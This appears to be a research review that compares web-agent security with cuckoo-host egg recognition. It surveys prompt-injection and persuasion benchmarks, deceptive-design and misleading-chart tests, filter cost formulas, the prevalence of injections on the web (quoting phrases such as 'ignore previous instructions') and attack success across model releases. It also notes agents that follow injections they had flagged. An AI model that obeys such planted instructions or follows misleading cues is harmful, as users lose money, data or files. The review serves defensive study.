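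Wang and Liang (2023), in *Random egg laying in host nests, rather than egg-matching*, reply that redstarts may have removed badly matched eggs before anyone saw them. The researchers checked nests from five in the afternoon and again the next morning, but cuckoos can lay until dusk. If redstarts removed mismatched eggs overnight, random laying would look like choice. In *Differences in the costs and benefits of choosiness* (2023), Zhang and colleagues suggest that cuckoos may match eggs in some places and not others because choosing a nest is not always worth the effort.

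The categories also have to be about equally common. Suppose half of all hosts laid one type of egg and a tenth laid each of five other types. If parasites laid the types in the same proportions, their eggs would match in 0.5² + 5 × 0.1², or 30%, of nests. If all parasites laid the most common type, their eggs would match in 50%. The zitting cisticola's six categories are roughly equally common.

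Finally, each host's young have to fall into one category. The fan-tailed gerygone of New Caledonia has both pale and dark chicks, sometimes in the same brood. In a mixed brood, a cuckoo chick of either colour would match one of the host's own chicks. Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2018), in *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, found that pale and dark gerygone chicks differed more from each other than a cuckoo chick did from the host chicks it resembled. Yet parents threw out cuckoo chicks and never their own, so they probably use other cues as well as appearance.

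### Why other hosts may lack categories

The comparison covers only four host species and cannot prove that categories cause the low error rates. Something else about zitting cisticolas could be responsible. Dixit and colleagues think a better ability to see small differences is unlikely to explain the result, because it should reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. More distinctive or more consistent eggs are also unlikely to explain it, since birds tend to gain one at the expense of the other.

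Categories are a property of a population, but selection acts on individuals, which may explain why prinias and red-faced cisticolas lack them despite their usefulness. Suppose parasites copy the common blue and white eggs. A female that lays an intermediate egg then has a signature that no parasite matches, so she raises more young. As her descendants spread, they fill the gap between the categories, and the whole population loses the advantage of having them. Selection for more complex markings could have the same effect, because it may act on many genes that each change the egg slightly. Zitting cisticolas, which still have categories, may not have lost them yet.

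### Predictions about marks of origin

Two predictions about web agents follow from this view, although both are inferences from research on birds.

Discrete marks of origin should reduce both false acceptances and false rejections. A harness could label each passage as coming from the user, the site's owner or a third party, as some software designs do. An agent could then ignore a polite instruction hidden in a product review, yet still carry out an unusual request from its user. Researchers could test the same agent on the same pages with and without labels. Fewer false acceptances alone would not support the prediction, because a stricter agent would also make fewer. The prediction would be wrong if the labelled agent refused as much harmless content as an unlabelled agent that blocked the same share of attacks. Researchers should also compare the labels with a graded trust score, since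 the cisticola's advantage seems to come from sharp categories.

Labels may help less when one source provides both harmless and hostile instructions, much as one gerygone brood can contain both colours of chick. For example, a user might ask an agent to follow the directions in a colleague's email that also quotes a stranger's message. But software may avoid the conflict between distinctiveness and consistency. In their 2023 paper on prinias, Dixit and colleagues point out that computers can produce complex digital signatures and repeat them exactly, using negligible resources.

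The gain should disappear if attackers can see and copy the mark. A cuckoo finch often fails because she cannot change her egg to suit the nest, but an attacker who knows which word marks the user's instructions can put that word on a web page. If the harness chose a secret mark from a million possibilities for each session, a single guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right. To test this, researchers could tell some attackers nothing about the mark, others how the harness chooses it, and others the mark itself. Only the last group should do as well as attackers facing an agent that uses no mark, or better if the agent trusts anything that carries the mark. The prediction would be wrong if agents resisted instructions with a copied mark just as often as instructions without one. It does not apply to a mark that attackers can see but cannot reproduce for their own text, such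 as a cryptographic signature that the harness checks.

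## Do web agents follow page cues that no longer predict a good outcome?

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a shop to see what AI agents respond to. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers made 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigned badges at random, so a badge gave no information about the product.

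The table shows how each change affected a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Scarcity messages made Gemini less likely to choose a product and had no clear effect on the other two models. Position affected all three models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row, while GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect.

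To compare these effects with price, the researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice. Each feature of a product adds to its score, *U*, or subtracts from it. The chance that the agent chooses product *j* is:

exp(*Uⱼ*) / Σ exp(*Uₖ*)

where the sum runs over all eight products. Suppose a badge adds *b* to the score, and the score falls by *p* times the logarithm of the price. The badge then makes up for multiplying the price by exp(*b*/*p*). For Claude Sonnet 4, *b* is 1.060 and *p* is 1.623, which gives 1.92. The agent would be as likely to buy a product with the badge for $19.20 as the same product without it for $10.

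This is an equal-preference trap by the two-part test, because the badge is meaningless and the user pays almost twice as much. But the price difference is an estimate from the fitted model, and a badge in a real shop may carry some information. The position effects show only a bias, since a product in the top row may be as good as any other.

Allouah and colleagues also gave agents eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the best-rated one 28.7% of the time. These agents usually chose the better product, so they were not in a trap.

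### How much extra an agent will pay

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much an agent will overpay. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications and added a promotional sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The meaningless sentence creates an equal-preference trap at that price and a severe trap at smaller markups, where the model usually buys the more expensive product.

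The main dataset has 113,472 trials on seven models. These are the results for headphones on three of them:

| Sentence added to the product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Top best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
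| Few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Return rate in favourable wording | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

Most of these results do not prove a trap, because a product that experts recommend may be worth more. The exception is the last row, where one product's description gave the share of buyers who keep it and the other's gave the share who return it, but both figures expressed the same fact. GPT-4o usually bought the product with the favourable wording until it cost about 22% more. The user gained nothing for the extra money, so this result passes both parts of the test.

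How often an agent follows a cue when prices are equal is a poor guide to how much harm the cue does. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the scarcity message 95% of the time, but it stopped choosing that product once it cost about 2% more. It chose the product with favourable wording only 72% of the time at equal prices, but would accept a much larger price difference for it. Some models are also not very sensitive to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%.

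Comparing the two customer claims partly tests for a response to supernormal stimuli. Of six models, four would pay more for a product with a claim of 100,000 customers than with a claim of 10,000, and one would pay slightly less. The sixth, Nova Micro, still chose the product at more than double the price with either claim. The wording changed along with the number, so the number alone may not explain the differences. The experiment also does not show what happens beyond the normal range, because a popular product could really have 100,000 customers.

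A cue can also fail when another feature is wrong, just as the green bottles failed to attract jewel beetles. GPT-4o would pay about 22% more for a coffee machine recommended by relevant experts, but only 2% more for one recommended by audio experts.

### When better evidence is available

Promotional sentences have less influence when products differ in ways that matter more. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models a pair of product pages in a working web shop. They added a sentence below one product's title, such as an expert endorsement, a popularity claim or a special offer. They ran over 80,000 trials, some with the products' real ratings and prices and others in which they made these equal. For GPT-5, each advantage increased the chance of choosing a product by this many percentage points:

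| Differences between the products | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and price | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Price only | – | 75.5 | 21.7 |
| Neither | – | – | 53.3 |

GPT-5 seems to rely mainly on ratings, then on price, and on the promotional sentence when it has little else to base its choice on. The 53.3-point effect shows a bias but not a trap, because neither product had a better rating or price.

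Thirty people made the same choices with the real ratings and prices, and the added sentences shifted their choices by 9.9 points. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure, but in their results the sentences shifted the choices of nine of the 17 models less than they shifted people's. The other eight models' choices shifted more, by up to 37 points.

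A higher rating made agents 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product in 14 models. In people, the effect was 5 points and not statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues cite evidence that customer ratings are often a poor guide to objective quality. If so, agents could be in an accidental trap on ordinary shopping sites, but the experiment did not measure which product was better.

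*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this because it scores each recommendation as right or wrong. In its shopping tasks, claims about how many units a product had sold lowered accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across all the models, so the claims led models to recommend worse products.

### Taking the first offer

Agents may also favour whichever seller replies first. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which agents for customers search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The researchers measured how well each customer did:

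benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the items usually cost $20, an agent that buys all of them for $18 gains $22 for its customer. An agent that pays $18 at a restaurant without the parking the customer wanted loses $18.

Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, while the third offer rarely succeeded. This shows that the order of offers affects the choice, but not that the agents turned down better offers.

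A second experiment did find a loss to customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists bring more early offers from unsuitable businesses, which agents then accept. If they are right, early offers are a trap, but the extra text may instead have confused the models, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

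### Deceptive design

The clearest evidence of traps comes from deceptive design. Cuvin and colleagues tested agents on 700 tasks in which a deceptive element could lead to an avoidable outcome that the user didn't want, such as an unrequested item in the order. For 600 of these tasks, they also built a version of the site without the deceptive element. On these control sites, agents never ended up with the bad outcome and completed at least 98.7% of tasks. With the deceptive element, agents ended up with the bad outcome in 60% to 79% of attempts.

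The researchers also tested 200 people without warning them about the designs. The gap between agents and people depended on the type of design.

| Type of design | Agents misled | People misled |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about what other customers do | 60–94% | 18% |
| Time pressure | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misleading wording or appearance | 47–66% | 23% |
| Obstacles to the option the user wants | 86–100% | 44% |
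| Items or charges added without asking | 50–86% | 55% |

Not all of these failures show that the agent preferred the bad option. It may have overlooked an added charge, or an obstacle may have kept it from finding the better option. The first three types are better evidence of traps, because the design makes the bad option look attractive.

*SusBench* brings such tests closer to ordinary browsing by inserting nine types of deceptive design into 55 live websites. It tested five agents on 313 tasks and found that some designs affected certain agents more than others.

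### Misleading charts

A chart's design can mislead even when the data are correct, for instance if the axis exaggerates a small difference. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, built 140 pairs of web tasks that differed only in whether the chart was clear or misleading. The agent had to read the chart on a dashboard and submit a decision, such as which region to prioritize. One option was correct, one matched the misleading impression and one was irrelevant.

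Across 13 models, average success fell from 77.4% with clear charts to 43.2% with misleading ones. The models failed 689 times on the misleading version of a task they had solved with the clear chart. In 616 of those failures (89%), they chose the option the misleading chart suggested, so the charts usually led them to a particular mistake rather than just confusing them.

The wrong decision was worse for the user, and the correct one was available. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash chose the misleading option more often than the correct one on tasks they had solved with clear charts, so they were in a severe trap. Most of the other models still chose correctly more than half the time.

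### Prompt injection and persuasion

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether techniques that persuade people also make prompt injections more effective. They placed injections in copies of six popular websites, in places where ordinary users can write. They combined 18 everyday tasks with 35 injections, which covered seven principles of persuasion, and tested six models on all 630 combinations. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

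Attacks succeeded in 25% of runs. Appeals to what other people do succeeded most often, in 172 of 540 runs (32%). Appeals to authority succeeded in 24%, and appeals to a shared identity succeeded least often, in 99 of 540 (18%). In two small tests, making small changes to fit an injection to the user's task raised its success rate from 3% to 19% and from 7% to 17%.

Leaving the task for an attacker's site is clearly worse for the user, but agents did so in well under half of the runs. Most results in this benchmark therefore show false acceptance, not the preference that a trap requires. The test also stops at the click, so it does not measure how much harm would follow.

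### Which kinds of attack have measurements

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, classifies hostile content by the part of an agent's work it attacks. In the paper, "trap" means content designed to exploit agents, not an evolutionary trap. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* lists the six targets. The table matches these targets to the experiments, but the matching is an inference.

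| Target | Measurements in these experiments |
|---|---|
| Perception | None that isolate differences between what people and machines see |
| Reasoning | Promotional claims, deceptive design and misleading charts |
| Memory | None |
| Action | Prompt injections that redirect the agent |
| Interactions between many agents | Preference for the first offer, but without an attacker |
| The human supervisor | None |

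Franklin says that researchers have demonstrated attacks of every type. A demonstration proves that an attack can work, but not how often it does.

### Checking a second source

An agent that checks a misleading cue against other evidence can sometimes correct itself. In one of the chart tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, the misleading answer. It then listed the values as 41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater, switched to surface water and submitted the right answer.

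Telling an agent to check the evidence did not reliably produce such corrections. Li and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5.4 general guidance on verifying charts. It solved 20 misleading tasks it had failed without the guidance, but failed 17 it had solved without it, so its total rose only from 57 to 60 out of 140.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but customers did no better as a result.

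None of these experiments measured how often agents consult sources the seller does not control. In the shopping tests, nearly everything the agent could read came from the shop. The experiments therefore cannot show whether an agent that compared independent sources would avoid these traps.

The chart experiment supports the prediction that changing the page can work at least as well as warning the agent. Six models averaged 40.8% with misleading charts. The average rose to 45.6% with a general warning and to 76.4% when clear charts replaced the misleading ones. Warnings may work better when they name the cue. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user distrusted experts, expert endorsements lost nearly all their influence.

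### Whether more capable models are misled less

The evidence is mixed, partly because a weak agent may fail before the page can mislead it. Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of one model, Qwen-2.5-VL. The smallest reached the bad outcome in 38.5% of attempts and the largest in 73.7%, which they interpret as a sign that more capable models are more susceptible. But the smallest model completed the user's task in only 11.7% of attempts, so about half of its attempts ended in neither outcome. The largest completed the task in 38.6% of attempts. Bad outcomes therefore outnumbered successes by 3.3 to 1 in the smallest model and 1.9 to 1 in the largest.

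More reasoning did not help either. When the researchers raised the limit on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning from 256 to 16,384 tokens (the units of text a model processes), bad outcomes rose from 37.6% to 71.2%, while successes rose only from 16.4% to 26.9%. In one task, a pop-up urged visitors to buy one air fryer. With little reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another product. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a sign of quality and bought the air fryer. OpenAI's o3 was about equally susceptible at every level of reasoning.

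Newer models did better with misleading charts, but not at every step.

| Model | Success with clear charts | Success with misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |

More capable models resisted prompt injection better. In Korgul and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 completed 89% of ordinary tasks and followed 13% of injections, while DeepSeek-R1 completed 67% and followed 43%. Llama 4 Maverick followed only 17%, but it completed just 22% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed before an injection could affect it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted fake awards, invented reviews and injected instructions almost completely, while GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several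 of these.

One possible explanation is that capability helps an agent recognise an instruction unrelated to its task, but helps less when the misleading content looks like evidence about the task. An agent is supposed to use the charts on a dashboard, and the same may be true of endorsements. When ratings and prices were equal, a promotional sentence shifted GPT-5's choices by 53 points but shifted the choices of GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, by only 12. Choosing by the only available difference is reasonable if the sentence is true, but it makes the more capable model easier to mislead if a seller lies.

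## What do defences cost a web agent, and how common are hostile pages?

A reed warbler benefits from rejecting suspicious eggs only if cuckoos parasitise enough nests to make up for its mistakes. By the same reasoning, a filter that blocks suspicious pages before a web agent reads them is worth using only if enough pages are hostile. Applying this calculation to web agents is an inference, and it requires measuring how much harm the filter's errors do and how common hostile pages are.

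### When a filter is worth using

The calculation uses five quantities:

- *h*, the share of pages that are hostile
- *d*, the share of attacks the filter stops
- *f*, the share of harmless pages the filter blocks
- *F*, the cost of one false rejection
- *H*, the harm from one successful attack

On an average page, the filter prevents harm worth *hdH* and causes losses worth (1 − *h*)*fF*. It is worth using when *hdH* is larger, which means when:

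*h* / (1 − *h*) > *fF* / (*dH*)

This is the warbler's critical rate, with *fF* in place of *c* and *dH* in place of *b*.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a filter blocks 2% of harmless pages and stops 90% of attacks, and that an attack does 100 times as much harm as blocking a harmless page. The filter is then worth using if more than about one page in 4,500 is hostile. If the two do equal harm, it is worth using only if more than about 2% of pages are hostile.

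The formula assumes that every attack would succeed without the filter. If only a share *s* would succeed, *sH* replaces *H*, so a filter adds less to an agent that already resists most attacks. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result doesn't rule out a 1% success rate, which would produce 129 failures in a row about a quarter of the time. At 1%, *sH* in the example falls from 100 to 1, and the filter is again worth using only above about 2%.

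False alarms also add up over a task. If each page independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a 30-page task has a 45% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98³⁰). If false alarms cluster on certain sites, fewer tasks will have one, but those tasks may have several.

### What filters cost in tests

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain a prompt injection. Most of the injections came from live websites. The researchers tested existing models as detectors on 9,175 pairs and trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table shows some results for pages converted to simplified text. The last column is a calculation that assumes false alarms are independent.

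| Detector | Pages classified correctly | Harmless pages flagged | Chance of a false alarm in 30 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93.2% | 7.4% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 15.1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 21.2% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.9% | 3.8% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 68.7% | over 99% |

The harmless pages were copies of pages on which someone had placed an injection, so they may be harder to classify than ordinary pages.

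BrowseSafe-Guard also has a more lenient setting, which flags 0.9% of harmless pages. The published scores imply that it catches about 84% of attacks, compared with 94% at the stricter setting. If an attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the stricter setting is better only when more than about one page in 160 is hostile. This fits the equilibrium view's prediction that the best defence lets some attacks through.

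Chen and colleagues measured lost tasks by putting the filter BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the filter flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page. On clean pages, the agent completed 97.9% of tasks without the filter and 91.2% with it. The filter flagged 6.9% of those pages, so nearly every false alarm seems to have made the agent fail a task.

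In return, the filter cut the success rate of the original injections from 4.0% to 1.4%. If a successful attack is as bad as 100 lost tasks, then by these results the filter is worthwhile only when more than about one page in 40 is hostile. Attackers who revise their injections succeed far more often, which would lower that threshold.

Other filters interrupt agents much less. *WARD* (2026) tested guard models on 802 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The larger version of its own guard raised false alarms at 0.25% of steps and reduced the agent's performance by 0.25%. An earlier guard, WebAgentGuard-8b, raised false alarms at 13.1% of steps and reduced performance by 7.9%. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a layered defence for agents that retrieve documents had a false alarm rate of 5.7%, mostly from harmless text that reads like instructions,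 such as technical documentation.

A filter with few false alarms may miss unfamiliar attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested WARD's larger guard on pop-ups that looked ordinary but had a button leading to an attacker's page or file. Attacks on a browser agent succeeded 89.3% of the time with no defence and 87.0% with the guard. After the researchers retrained the guard on these pop-ups, no attack succeeded, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser agent and from 1.1% to 38.9% for an agent that clicks by screen position.

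Blocking every attack was therefore possible, but it caused many false alarms. If an attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, retraining the browser agent's guard does more good than harm only when more than about one pop-up in 115 is hostile. Defences that better distinguish hostile content from harmless content can reduce false alarms. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), which studied AI systems that detect phishing sites, found that a stronger defence did little damage to capable models' judgement of harmless, unfamiliar sites.

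Filters also take time and money. BrowseSafe-Guard takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds per page, depending on the page's format, so checking 30 pages one at a time adds about two to six seconds and costs about half a cent in computing. Using one of the frontier models as the detector would cost $0.57 to $5.42 for the same 30 pages.

### What it costs to ask the user

A harness can ask the user to approve a doubtful action instead of blocking it. If the alarm is false, the user can approve the action with a click and the task continues, but each prompt takes some of their attention. The best measurements come from coding agents, so they are only indirect evidence about web agents.

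Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the coding agent's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. According to Hyrax's account of Anthropic's results, in a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, people stopped 143 (14%) and an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

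That decline lowers *d* in the formula. Dangerous commands would have to be more than three times as common late in a session for the prompts to be worth the same trouble.

Many people stop reading permission prompts or turn them off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people and found that only 3 read the prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of the reports, the agent acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

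These findings partly support the prediction that disruptive defences weaken. Users abandoned a defence that interrupted them, but none of the studies tracked whether they did so because attacks had become rare.

Fewer approval prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), attackers could split a large payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack always worked without a limit on the total and never worked with one.

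### How common prompt injections are on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". Tutorials and news articles use the same phrases, so the researchers reviewed the matches, grouping similar ones. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

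At that rate, a task covering 30 random pages has about one chance in 4,100 of including an injection, compared with a 45% chance of a false alarm from the example filter. The filter would be worth using only if an attack did at least about 2,800 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is possible when the agent can spend thousands of dollars, but unlikely when it only summarises pages.

Most of the injections do not try to harm the agent's user. Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two other search services, for a total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, and sorted them by purpose. Some injections have more than one purpose.

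| Purpose | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The disruptive group includes 157 attempts, on 141 pages, to make the system run commands, some of which would delete files or databases. These attempts and those at data theft appear on at most 151 pages in total. Even if all those pages had come from Common Crawl, that would be about one page in 8 million.

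Many of these injections also fail. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four formats. Models with unpublished weights followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs. Small open models followed it in 8% of runs when given the page as plain text. Summarising is simpler than shopping or sending email, so these rates may not hold for agents that take actions.

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google also searched Common Crawl. Some of the prompt injections they found were jokes, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone, and some gave helpful guidance for AI summaries. Others were meant to make assistants recommend the site's business or to keep AI systems away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November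 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no totals, so the increase could be from a very small number.

Security companies find a larger share of harmful attempts. In *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), Kaleli, Farooqi and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks describe pages that tell agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes or delete a database. Of the injections the company detected, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to make unauthorised payments. These shares do not give a value for *h*, which would also require a count of harmless pages.

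### Why one agent's risk differs from the average

A crawl is a poor measure of the risk to a particular agent. Common Crawl omits most pages behind a login, and a hostile site can show its injection only to AI agents. The search by Khodayari and colleagues also misses instructions in images and many that use unfamiliar wording or other languages. They therefore call their count a lower bound.

Agents also visit some kinds of sites more than others. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones, though job and shopping sites had higher rates even among popular domains. Rates were lower for banking and air travel. An agent that searches for jobs may therefore encounter more injections than one that books flights.

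Private content may matter more than public pages. Of the 32,187 injections from live use in *BrowseSafe++*, 5,342 were in shared documents and 651 in email. Anyone who knows a user's address can send an email for the agent to read. A targeted user could receive a far higher share of hostile messages than average.

Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million different pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that a classifier or a list of phrases had marked as suspicious. A panel of three models confirmed injections on 58,036 of them, or 5.3%. The share of hostile pages among all the pages the agent read cannot be calculated from these figures, because the researchers do not report the total. But the results show how a search for something rare produces mostly false alarms, as Autzen's cockroach does when toads are scarce.

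### Do agents become stricter when the risk is higher?

Reed warblers reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo, and the equilibrium view predicts that a well-adjusted agent would also respond to stakes and warning signs. There is some evidence about stakes. Chen and colleagues let an attacker revise the original injection after each failure, for up to 64 attempts per task. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attacks succeeded in 41% of cases when the attacker was trying to change the agent's answer, but in 8% when the attacker was trying to change something else, such as a file or message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. Kimi K2 was almost equally vulnerable to both, at 97% and 91%.

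Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 may be more careful when an action has consequences. But changing a file or sending a message can take more steps than altering an answer, so attacks that require those actions may be harder to carry out. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give agents the same instruction in tasks that differ only in their stakes.

Agents often fail to use warning signs they can recognise. Across 15 models, Chen and colleagues recorded 11,035 cases in which a model followed an injection during a task. In 8,182 of these (74%), the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. The researchers told the models to look for attacks in that test, but not during the task. Daurian redstarts also keep some eggs they have recognised as foreign, and do so more often when parasitism is unlikely. Whether agents adjust to risk in a similar way is unknown from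 this study, because the researchers did not vary the risk.

Developers can write rules for how an agent adjusts its defences. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides which commands to block, but the user takes over if it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that users cannot easily reverse. Users make similar distinctions. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants would use automatic approval only for low-stakes tasks.

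### Who bears the costs

A warbler loses offspring whether it throws out its own egg or raises a cuckoo, so natural selection favours a balance between the two errors. A web agent's errors affect several people. The user loses money in a successful attack and time when a filter blocks a harmless page. The developer pays for the checks and may lose customers who dislike refusals. The owner of a harmless shop loses a sale when the filter blocks the shop's page, but does not choose how strict the filter is.

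The best setting for one party may therefore be wrong for another. Suppose the developer in the first example bears all the harm from false rejections, through complaints and lost customers, but only a tenth of the harm from attacks. The filter then benefits the developer only if more than about one page in 450 is hostile, whereas users benefit once about one in 4,500 is. A developer that fears lawsuits or bad publicity might instead make the filter stricter than users would like.

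People may disagree about which pages are hostile. Site operators placed 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, often to protect content or detect bots. An instruction not to reuse a personal profile hinders a user who wants the agent to copy it, but protects the person the profile describes. So *h* depends on whose interests the filter is meant to serve.

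## Does escalation between web agents and attackers settle down?

In Takasu's model, cuckoos and their hosts reach a stable mix of hosts that accept cuckoo eggs and hosts that reject them. Real prinias and cuckoo finches, however, have kept changing for fifty years. The contest between web agents and attackers could follow either course, or it could end because attacks stop being worthwhile. Extending these ideas to software is an inference, but the three outcomes would look different in the data.

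| Course | New attacks on new agents | Old attacks on new agents | What attackers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are priced out | Success falls and stays low | Fail | Make fewer attempts |
| Both sides keep changing | Success goes up and down, or holds steady | Fail | Keep inventing new forms |
| A stable level of success remains | Success holds steady | Work about as often as before | Reuse the same forms |

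Researchers cannot always tell from the success rate of new attacks whether agents and attackers are still changing or have settled, because the rate can hold steady while both sides change. Prinia and cuckoo finch eggs, for example, stayed about equally hard to tell apart as both changed. Researchers therefore also need to try old attacks on new agents.

### Attack success from release to release

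Anthropic tests browser agents on prepared tasks where the pages contain prompt injections, and counts how often an agent follows the injected instructions. It has replaced the tests as its models improved, so only rates from the same test are comparable.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a test that allowed 100 attempts per environment. Attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, and 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5. New safeguards that scan pages for injections reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%.

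Anthropic later reran this test with a new scoring system and reports in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without the safeguards. It retired the test and adopted one with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. In the new test, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the new test allowed.

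The best safeguards of November 2025 soon became much less effective. In the old test they prevented more than four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 4.5, but in the new one they lowered the success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%, or by about a twentieth. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that defences that did well on fixed tests have generally done much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

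Another test had 129 environments with ten attempts in each. Most of the results below come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, and those for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the news site VentureBeat. All the models reasoned before acting, and none had extra safeguards.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Environments with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | – |
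| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

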